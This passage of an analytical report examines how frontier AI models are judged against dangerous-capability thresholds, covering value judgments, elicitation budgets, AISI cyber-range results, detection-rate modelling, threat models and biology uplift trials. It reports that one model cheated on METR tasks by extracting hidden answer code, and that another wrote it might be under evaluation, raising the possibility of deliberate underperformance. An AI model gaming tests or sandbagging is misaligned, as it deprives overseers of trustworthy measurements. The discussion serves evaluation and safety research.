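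OpenAI's handling of Astra tests both positions. In August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, which is close to one of Betz's examples of a hedged finding, "We have not been able to refute, that …". This was a much weaker claim than its September conclusion that Astra had crossed. But ruling out a crossing also requires a standard of evidence, and a company with a laxer standard might have done so on the same results. Betz could answer that the company should publish the results and drop the phrase "rule out".

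That would work, but the official who reads the report then has to do more of the interpreting, perhaps without knowing much about elicitation. A finding can also be too hedged to be useful. "It is possible that this model has crossed the threshold" is true of many frontier models, so it gives an official little help in choosing between them.

Other critics doubt that advisers can hedge so freely. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the panel does not avoid the need to "translate" claims. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts the criticism of Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for science advisers, partly because of the format in which they must report results. For example, an AI evaluator who may report only "below High" or "High" has to round an in-between result up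 or down, and rounding down is riskier for the public. An authority could remedy this by requiring a format that allows in-between results.

Betz's defence therefore succeeds for the laboratory's report, at least when the form leaves room to state the uncertainties. It doesn't extend to the decision about whether the model crossed the threshold, because somebody has to turn the hedged report into a yes or a no.

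### Questions that science cannot answer

Further testing can't settle every question of fact. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can put to science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples is whether a low dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Testing this directly at the 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice.

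Another example is the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can combine the failure rates of the parts to get a figure such as one in 10 million per reactor per year. But they can't prove they have thought of every way a reactor could fail, and testing the figure directly would mean running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

The effect of an AI model on rare catastrophes is probably trans-scientific as well. Suppose major biological attacks happened once a century on average, and a new model doubled that rate. Even if researchers knew the old rate exactly and nothing else changed, they would need about 900 years of records for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. The effect also depends on what a few people decide to do, and Weinberg thought that science would never predict individual behaviour well.

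Narrower questions can still be scientific. Weinberg thought science could determine what would happen if all of a reactor's safety rods failed at the wrong moment, but he considered whether they could ever all fail at once a trans-scientific question. Similarly, a laboratory can find out whether Astra can break into a particular browser, but not how often people would use such a model to cause a disaster. A capability threshold gives the laboratory a question it can answer. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how that capability relates to harm, which is partly a guess.

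A letter in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. Many questions about uplift seem to be the second kind, since a large enough trial could settle them. But regulators may have to decide before the results arrive, and they then have to treat the question as if science could not answer it. The law professor Wendy Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, cites an estimate that a study of a chemical's cancer risk can take two to 40 years. Anthropic's slow laboratory trials pose the same problem.

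Weinberg said scientists' one duty in such cases is to make clear where the science ends. He admitted that they find this hard. In a bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither side was quite willing to say that the question could not be resolved.

### Risk assessment and risk management

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, distinguished risk assessment from risk management in a 1983 report usually called the Red Book. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how serious a harm is, and risk management decides what to do about it. The Council wanted agencies to keep the two distinct in their thinking but did not recommend putting them in separate organisations. It recognised that assessors also make policy choices when the science is inconclusive, and it recommended written guidelines for those choices.

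For AI, evaluations would fall under assessment, and decision rules and safeguards under management. Wagner's account of chemical regulation shows why the two are hard to separate. To find a safe level of formaldehyde in drinking water, an agency first has to decide whether to count all tumours in test animals or only malignant ones, which is largely a policy choice. Statisticians can then measure the effect of high doses. The agency then needs a model to estimate the effect of low doses, and an assumption about how much more sensitive people are than animals.

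Scientific and policy steps alternate, so scientists can't finish their part and then hand over the result. The choices made along the way can also affect the result more than the data do. For the same exposure to the sweetener saccharin, estimates ranged from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancer cases per million, depending on the risk model.

The Council revised its approach in 1996. *Understanding Risk*, its report that year, recommended that agencies design the analysis around the decision they face, and that experts, officials and the people affected deliberate together from the beginning, including about which harms to study. For AI, this would give the public a say in the threat models before testing starts. People who worry about attacks by skilled groups, for instance, could object to a plan that tests only how much a model helps novices.

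### The science charade and its reverse

Wagner's "science charade" is the practice of exaggerating what science contributed to a decision to avoid answering for the policy choices in it. James Conrad recounts one of her examples in *The Reverse Science Charade* (2003). The EPA published 15 pages of scientific justification for its 1979 ozone standard, although the science only narrowed the choice to a wide range. The agency's head later conceded that the choice was a value judgment. According to Wagner, agencies have good reasons to do this, including the hope that judges will defer to their expertise. The practice makes it harder for the public, the courts and even other officials to take part in the decision.

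An AI developer would be doing the same thing if it announced "our evaluations show the model is below the threshold" when the finding depended on which of two defensible elicitation corrections it chose. Even if all the numbers were accurate, readers would not know that the other, equally reasonable correction would have led to restrictions on the model.

Conrad warns of the opposite fault, exaggerating the limits of science to justify a policy choice. He wrote as a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, an industry body with an interest in how the EPA regulates chemicals, but his point is fair. He notes that questions can move from policy to science. For example, the EPA used to apply a standard safety factor to account for differences between animals and people, but toxicologists can increasingly calculate how a dose translates. An agency that insists such a question is a matter of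 policy may be ignoring evidence that would limit its choices.

This danger is at least as serious for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic openly acknowledge their discretion with the terms "holistic judgment" and "expects", but a company could use either term to reach whatever finding suited it. As a safeguard, the company can say before testing which results would change its mind. If no result would, the tests are not informing the decision. To guard against Wagner's charade, the company should also say if another reasonable view of the harm from errors would change the finding, and defend the view it took.

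### Who has to make the value choices

Rudner and Douglas make a strong case that nobody can decide whether a model has crossed the threshold without some view of how bad each mistake would be. Calculation doesn't remove that need, since the formula in the earlier example gave an answer only after someone had chosen how bad one mistake was relative to the other. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that formal methods cannot resolve some of the trade-offs in research.

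But someone other than the tester can make that choice. A regulator could have told the pathologists to count every borderline growth as a tumour, or to report totals with and without the borderline growths. An authority could likewise tell an AI evaluator how to score a partly working exploit and what elicitation gap to assume. The evaluator would then be applying values that the authority chose and has to defend. Douglas objects to proposals that leave the consequences of error entirely to others, because scientists are as responsible as anyone else for the foreseeable results of their mistakes. That is a good reason for an evaluator to speak up about a reckless instruction, but not to quietly adjust the scores.

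No authority can foresee every choice, because some ambiguities appear only once the data come in. The evaluator can then stop and ask the authority, which takes time, or report the result under each option, which soon becomes unmanageable. Ten choices with two options each would give 1,024 versions of the result. In practice, evaluators will settle many of these questions themselves. That does little harm if the finding is the same under every option, but if it isn't, the evaluator is making part of the authority's decision.

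## How far test results depend on elicitation

Evaluators usually decide for themselves how hard to work at getting a good performance out of a model. In the earlier worked example, an assumed elicitation gap of 5 percentage points could change the finding. In experiments published in 2026, the gap ranged from close to zero to well over 20 points, depending on the model, the task and what the testers changed.

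### How much the scores move

In the broadest of these experiments, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). It used the same scaffold for every model and gave the models far more computing than usual, measured in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). It also let the models submit answers repeatedly and, in half of the runs, told them whether each answer was right. Each model attempted each task ten times.

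| Benchmark | Usual budget and raised budget (tokens) | Gain from the raised budget | Gain from repeated submissions | Gain from splitting the budget among ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard maths problems) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
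| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The gains are averages across the six models. They are in percentage points, except the 0.3 for HealthBench, which is on the benchmark's own scale. The FrontierMath gain is the weakest evidence because the experiment used only 12 of the benchmark's problems.

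No single change raised scores the most on every test. HealthBench scores hardly rose when a model could work for longer, but they rose by 28 points when the researchers split the same budget among ten separate attempts and counted only the best one. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A test procedure that suits one generation of models may therefore underrate the next.

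On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they were not. The more relevant figure depends on the harm. Someone attacking a computer often finds out at once whether an exploit works, while someone trying to grow a pathogen may not discover a mistake for days.

The number of attempts can reverse a comparison between models. According to the system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report OpenAI published with the model), GPT-5.5 solved 67% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks with one attempt at each and 90% with five. The older GPT-5.4 solved 71% with five attempts, so it would look better than GPT-5.5 if a tester gave it five attempts and GPT-5.5 only one. In OpenAI's own simulated attacks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials, so a model with only a 5% chance of success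 per trial would pass more than half the time.

In cybersecurity, larger token budgets have kept improving models' results up to the limits AISI has tested. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an experiment with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so the price would deter few attackers.

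These token budgets also affect time horizons, which AISI calculates for cyber tasks at a success rate of 80%. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the time horizon of the most capable models rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. A rule that halts development at a fixed time horizon, like the two-month limit proposed on LessWrong, would also have to specify a token budget.

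METR found much smaller effects in software engineering. In February, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. Neither specialised scaffold made a statistically significant difference. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code outperformed the general scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million, barely changed the time horizon.

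This is good evidence that some results hold up under different reasonable set-ups. But it covers only two models, and METR notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while the models in its tests worked alone.

Scaffolds used to matter far more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models might depend less on scaffolds, and METR's findings fit this. In cybersecurity, at least, much of the elicitation gap now seems to come from the computing budget.

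Refusals can also obscure a capability, but their effect is harder to quantify. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its biological content filters off, but the model still refused so often on one test that the results were hard to interpret. For their own tests, the US and UK governments also received a version of the model that refused less. An attacker who stole a model's weights could make a similar version, because further training can easily remove safeguards, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes.

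These experiments don't show how large the elicitation gap is for biological weapons. Extra computing has helped most clearly on tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. A model can't grow a pathogen to check a protocol, and AISI thinks extra computing may help less when feedback is absent, slow or noisy. Trials with people are a more direct way to measure the gap.

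### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's test "The Last Ones" shows how these choices affect a government's results. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts without passwords and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

Published figures differ on how often GPT-5.5 completed the attack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported 2 in 10 attempts. OpenAI's system card gives AISI's result as 1 in 10, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 3 in 10. It is unclear whether these figures come from the same runs or the same version of the model.

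Chance alone could produce differences of this size. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the true success rate, calculated with Wilson's method, which is standard for small samples and assumes that the attempts are independent.

| Successes in 10 attempts | True success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 28% |
| 1 | 2% to 40% |
| 2 | 6% to 51% |
| 3 | 11% to 60% |

If GPT-5.5's true success rate were 20%, ten attempts would produce one, two or three successes about 77% of the time and none about 11% of the time. Five attempts would produce none about a third of the time. AISI gave several earlier models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, only five attempts at the full budget.

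At a 6% success rate, an attacker would need about 50 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about five at 51%. In a real company, the failed attempts might also alert the security staff.

The token budget can affect the result more than chance does. No model that AISI tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, it would probably have recorded 0 out of 10 for GPT-5.5, and more attempts at that budget would not have helped much. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so AISI's figures may understate what the model could do with a larger budget.

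The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. That is well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which involves hardened targets, so even a 100% success rate on this test would not have shown that the model had crossed it.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

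A genuine success proves that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but a failure shows only that this effort didn't find the capability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because further training or a better scaffold might lead to success.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at first failed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version may have been more capable, so its success doesn't prove that the earlier one could have completed the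 attack.

Some failures come from the scoring rather than the model. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, the scoring software rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR noticed this when it read the transcripts of tasks on which a specialised scaffold had done surprisingly badly.

A failure after a thorough search is much better evidence than a failure after a brief one. To rule out a Critical finding for GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the model look for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers, in campaigns lasting several days. The model found promising leads but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI identified its main weakness as poor judgment about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into a usable attack. If testers know why a model failed, they can try to help it past that point, and they learn more if it still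 fails.

Successes need checking too. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon on software tasks and got three very different answers from the same runs:

- With cheating counted as failure, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
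- With the cheating attempts left out, it was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- With cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours, beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion is reasonable, but METR did not reach it by comparing a measurement with the threshold.

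METR also looked beyond its own tests in its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, basing its finding of low risk partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's training, expected capabilities and elicitation. An outside evaluator may therefore need to trust the developer's account of elicitation, even though a negative result is convincing only if the elicitation was thorough.

Negative results are weaker still if a model can recognise a test or underperform on purpose. Apollo Research did not find GPT-5.5 underperforming deliberately. But in about half the runs of one test that gave it a reason to do so, the model wrote that it might be in an evaluation, so its behaviour there may not show what it would do elsewhere.

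Testers can confirm a model's success by reading the transcript or repeating the attack, but after a failure they can't rule out that the model would have succeeded with a method they haven't tried.

### The chance of missing a crossing

A clean test result is more reassuring the more likely the test was to find the capability if it was there. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They put danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples. An AI system has a true level *y*, which rises as developers improve the system. Testers estimate *y* as the highest level at which any test detects a danger. They assume that tests for dangers above the true level always come back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

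A function *r*(*u*) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level *u* of danger. If the true level *y* is above the threshold *T*, the probability that the tests miss the crossing is

P(miss) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *T* to *y*.

Suppose the threshold is 5, the AI system has reached 10, and the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout. The integral is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the chance of a miss is e^−2.5, or about 8%. Suppose instead that the testers lacked the resources to build good tests for the more serious dangers, so the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The integral falls to 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to about 41%. If the threshold is well above the level where testing weakens, the chance of a miss exceeds 80%.

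Weak testing causes two kinds of failure in this model, one of which is underestimating danger. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, the estimate settles about 2 points below the true level on average, and the gap grows quickly once AI systems move into the range with few good tests.

Testers can also detect a crossing late. If danger rises by one point per time step, testers with a sensitivity of 0.5 detect the crossing about 1.5 steps late on average, compared with 0.5 steps for testers whose tests are four times as sensitive. These averages leave out crossings that the testers never detect, so the average delay falls to about 1.3 steps in the example where the chance of a miss rises to 41%. An authority that looked only at how quickly its testers had caught past crossings could think that weak testing was working well.

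Bova and colleagues also simulated a market in which developers spend less on new tests as competition increases. The early tests stay accurate until AI systems outgrow them, and the estimates then fall far behind just after the threshold. In that situation, the tests' record of accuracy gives false reassurance. They advise splitting the testing budget between dangers close to what current systems can do and more serious ones.

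The percentages are illustrations, not estimates for any real test. Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to determine. They also assume that tests cannot overstate a capability, but GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows that tests can.

Even so, officials need to know the chance of a miss before they clear an AI model. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and then the tests find nothing. If the tests would miss a real crossing 10% of the time, the probability of a crossing falls to about 4%. If they would miss it 40% of the time, the probability falls only to about 15%. Under the earlier rule that treats a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, officials should restrict any model with a probability above 4.8%. The same test result would therefore lead them to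 clear the model in the first case and restrict it in the second.

Better elicitation makes a test less likely to miss a dangerous capability. For instance, a test capped at 2.5 million tokens is likely to miss a model's ability to carry out long attacks. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a test is to miss a capability, so officials would have to guess.

### A test condition or a forecast

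Evaluators can address this problem by fixing the tools, the budget and the number of attempts, as metrologists fix the temperature when they define a steel rod's length. McFadyen and colleagues recommend treating these choices as "part of the measurement definition". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, similarly argues that a capability claim applies to only one test configuration if it omits the elicitation conditions.

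Standard conditions already work well for comparing models. In July, AISI ran The Last Ones on several developers' models, generally with ten attempts each and a limit of 100 million tokens. It found that GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. To make that comparison, AISI didn't need to predict what any attacker would do, and another laboratory with the same test could check the result.

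The comparison with temperature is imperfect because testers have no known rate for converting a score from one computing budget to another, as there is for the expansion of steel. With a budget 20 times as large, AISI's time horizon for the most capable models was about seven times as long, while METR's fourfold increase changed almost nothing. Newer models also tend to gain more from large budgets than older ones, so a correction based on the last generation would probably be too small for the next.

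Testers can partly address this problem by running each model at many computing budgets and reporting how its score changes. If the curve levels off, a low score is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when more computing stops helping a model complete harder tasks. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve that levels off with one scaffold may keep rising with another.

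The best elicitation standard also depends on the test's purpose. AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit to track progress over time, because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI says this limit understates what the models can do, so it would be a poor choice for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, evaluators have to test it under conditions that resemble what real attackers will do. Google DeepMind says the amount of elicitation should be comparable to what "a motivated bad actor would carry out", and acknowledges that there is no clear boundary on how much is enough. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators must be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities. They think this may be feasible against amateurs, but much harder against states, whose abilities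 are secret. Evaluators can have advantages, such as versions of the model that refuse less, but they lose many of these advantages if someone steals the weights. As prices fall, a criminal gang may also become able to afford what only a state can afford today.

An authority could write such a forecast into the test procedure. It might decide that a criminal group would spend $10,000 on computing for an attack and tell testers to spend the same. At AISI's average of $10 per run, that would pay for about 1,000 attempts at a single cyber task. Two laboratories that followed this instruction could compare their results. But the $10,000 would still be somebody's estimate of what criminals would spend, and the number of attempts would change with the price of computing.

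The forecast matters much less when the tests find a dangerous capability. If a model breaks into a hardened system for $60, we can conclude that criminals could afford it without knowing their budgets in detail. OpenAI's finding that Astra met the Critical threshold is another example. OpenAI describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access", and better elicitation could only have strengthened the finding.

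Clearing an AI model relies far more on the forecast. The tester has to judge that nobody covered by the threat model will get much more out of the AI model than the tester did, although some of those people may have more money, time or skill.

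## How far the finding depends on the threat model

Evaluators can't forecast how hard attackers will try until someone has said who the attackers are. The threat model identifies them and links a test score to a harm. A complete threat model specifies the actor, the harm, the steps leading to it, the bottleneck (the step at which the actor would fail without the AI's help) and the baseline for comparison.

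Suppose a model writes laboratory instructions as well as a good doctoral student does. Its score is the same whoever uses it, but how much it helps depends on the user. It might save a trained biologist a few weeks, and it might give a novice with a well-stocked laboratory exactly what they were missing. A novice who can't get the materials would be no closer to a weapon than before.

In CSIS's picture of a ladder and a gate, the height of the gate represents how hard it is for a particular actor to cause the harm, not how bad the harm would be. A model can explain uranium enrichment to anyone, but it can't supply centrifuges, so an ordinary person is still far from building a nuclear weapon. A state that already has nuclear engineers and civilian reactors may be close enough that a model's help with design and simulation would matter.

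CSIS recommends that evaluators report which bottleneck the model eases and which human and physical obstacles remain. It compares this to the marginal-risk approach in NIST's guidance on AI misuse, which is to assess how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has.

### The choice of actor

In a 2024 trial of GPT-4, OpenAI had experts and students work through the stages of creating a biological threat, with the model or with only the internet. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the experts' average score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that experts benefit more. Under a threshold for novices, only the students' gain would count. A threshold might focus on novices because there are so many of them, or on experts because they are already much closer to being able to create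 a biological threat.

Companies have made different choices about the actor. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, collected their cyber thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Four of them show the range:

| Company | Actor | What would count as a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of cyberattacks | "Material uplift" over public tools in finding and exploiting valuable new flaws |
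| Microsoft (its "High" level) | An attacker with low to medium skill | "Meaningful uplift" in carrying out highly disruptive attacks |
| Magic | A malicious expert, among others | At least a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure |
| Meta | No particular attacker | Automating a full attack on a well-protected company network, quickly or for much less than the black-market price |

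A model that helped only experts could cross Magic's threshold but not Amazon's. Two laboratories could therefore agree on what the model can do and still report opposite findings, each correct under its own policy. Jackson and colleagues complain that most industry thresholds aren't based on specific threat models at all, which leaves even more room for disagreement.

### Writing a plan and doing the work

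The choice of steps can matter as much as the choice of actor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a trial in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean that the AI users were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, about 34% of the AI group would have done so. If 50% of the internet group had, the share in the AI group would be about 82%.

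*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar effect in other computer-based work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructions, and attempted five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

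The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose beforehand, was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI either cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

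The trial turned out to be too small because so few participants succeeded. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A similar calculation gives it roughly a 90% chance of detecting a 4.7-fold increase. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI helped less with the laboratory work than with writing protocols, but it can't show whether AI helped a little or not at all.

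The UK report covers models released up to October 2025, so the two trials probably used models of about the same generation. Suppose one regulator sets a threshold at doubling a novice's odds of writing a feasible protocol, and another sets it at doubling a novice's chance of finishing the core laboratory work:

| Threshold | Estimate and confidence interval | If the evidence must show a crossing | If the evidence must rule one out |
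|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds of a feasible protocol | 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) | Crossed | Crossed |
| Doubles the chance of finishing the laboratory work | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Not crossed | Not cleared |

Two regulators could disagree about when to act without either making a scientific mistake. A cautious regulator might want to act once there is a feasible protocol, because that is a necessary step towards the harm. A regulator who cares only about what novices can actually make would wait for the laboratory result.

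A threshold could also count partial progress, and by that standard the laboratory trial looks less reassuring. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis they added later, they estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

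### Why the novices failed

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later reanalysis, explains part of the laboratory result by something other than tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get only from hands-on practice. Some readers took the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge is the bottleneck. The reanalysis drew on the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. Participants could do one step of that task, choosing the right materials, entirely at a computer.

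The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step because they had ordered the right materials. But many of them had also ordered wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 used the right materials with the right method. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) suggested by the original count. The rate might be lower for the others, since the 29 who chose correctly may have been more able.

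The AI models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience for security. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) likewise argues that safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may give false reassurance.

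It would take another trial to show whether newer models raise novices' success in the laboratory. But the reason novices fail matters for a threat model. Better chatbots will change little if the main problem is lack of practice. If bad advice is a large part of the problem, each new generation of models may help novices more, and a negative result from 2025 will quickly go out of date.

### The moving baseline

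Both virus trials compared AI with the internet alone, but internet access without AI is now hard to arrange. Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and AI-written search summaries, and four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with a different baseline. Novices used either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection used the trial as one input in judging Beam's marginal risk.

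If each model is compared with its predecessor, the accepted level of danger can rise without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at some dangerous task without AI, each new model multiplies the previous success rate by 1.3, and a regulator sets the threshold at double the baseline rate. The third model crosses the threshold if the baseline is a world without AI, since about 11% of novices succeed with it. But no model ever crosses if the baseline is the previous model, even though 41% of novices succeed with the eighth.

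Developers who use existing models as the baseline can reasonably argue that if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, holding back one more model protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits. The argument is strongest when the existing model has public weights, because nobody can withdraw them. It is weaker when the existing model runs on a company's servers behind safeguards, because the company can tighten the safeguards or take the model offline. Developers can also all make this argument at the same time by pointing to one another's models.

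The better baseline depends on the decision. An official considering a single release needs to know what it would add to the models already available, while one setting rules for the whole industry needs to know how much all the models together have increased what attackers can do. A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's framework, suits the industry-wide question. A trial could easily report both comparisons by including one group with an older AI model and another with no AI, but a regulator would still have to say which comparison triggers the restrictions.

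### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues propose turning the threat model into a calculation with a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values, depending on the values of the variables that feed into it. Analysts can fill in the tables from benchmarks, expert attempts to misuse a model, and reports of real attacks, then update them as evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing.

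A simple invented example shows how it works. Suppose a phishing campaign breaks into its target 2% of the time without a certain AI model and 6% of the time with it. Let *a* be the share of criminals who will use the model. The overall chance that a campaign succeeds is

0.06*a* + 0.02(1 − *a*).

If a regulator sets the limit at 4%, the model crosses it when more than half of criminals use the model. Two experts can therefore agree on every laboratory measurement and still reach different findings. One expects 40% of criminals to use the model, gets 3.6% and finds that it has not crossed the limit. The other expects 60%, gets 4.4% and finds that it has.

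The network makes the experts' disagreement easy to find, and evidence can then resolve it. Suppose each expert gives their initial estimate as much weight as ten observed campaigns. Investigators then examine 200 real campaigns and find that criminals used the model in 110 of them. The experts' estimates move to 54% and 55%. Both now put the overall chance of success at about 4.2%, so they agree that the model has crossed the threshold.

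This should work well for phishing, which is so common that data can soon outweigh the initial guess. Rare catastrophes such as biological attacks will never provide that much data, so the result will depend heavily on experts' probability estimates, which differ widely.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely humans were to cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

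They also forecast the results of the laboratory trial. The median virologist expected 30% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The median superforecaster expected 8% and 16%, much closer to the actual 6.6% and 5.2%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but it casts some doubt on whether specialists are the best people to supply the probabilities.

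The survey's respondents also did not expect harm to rise in proportion to capability. Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median forecast of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. After respondents had seen the real results and each other's forecasts, their answers to such questions fell within a much narrower range. That may be because they had better information, or because they moved towards the group's view.

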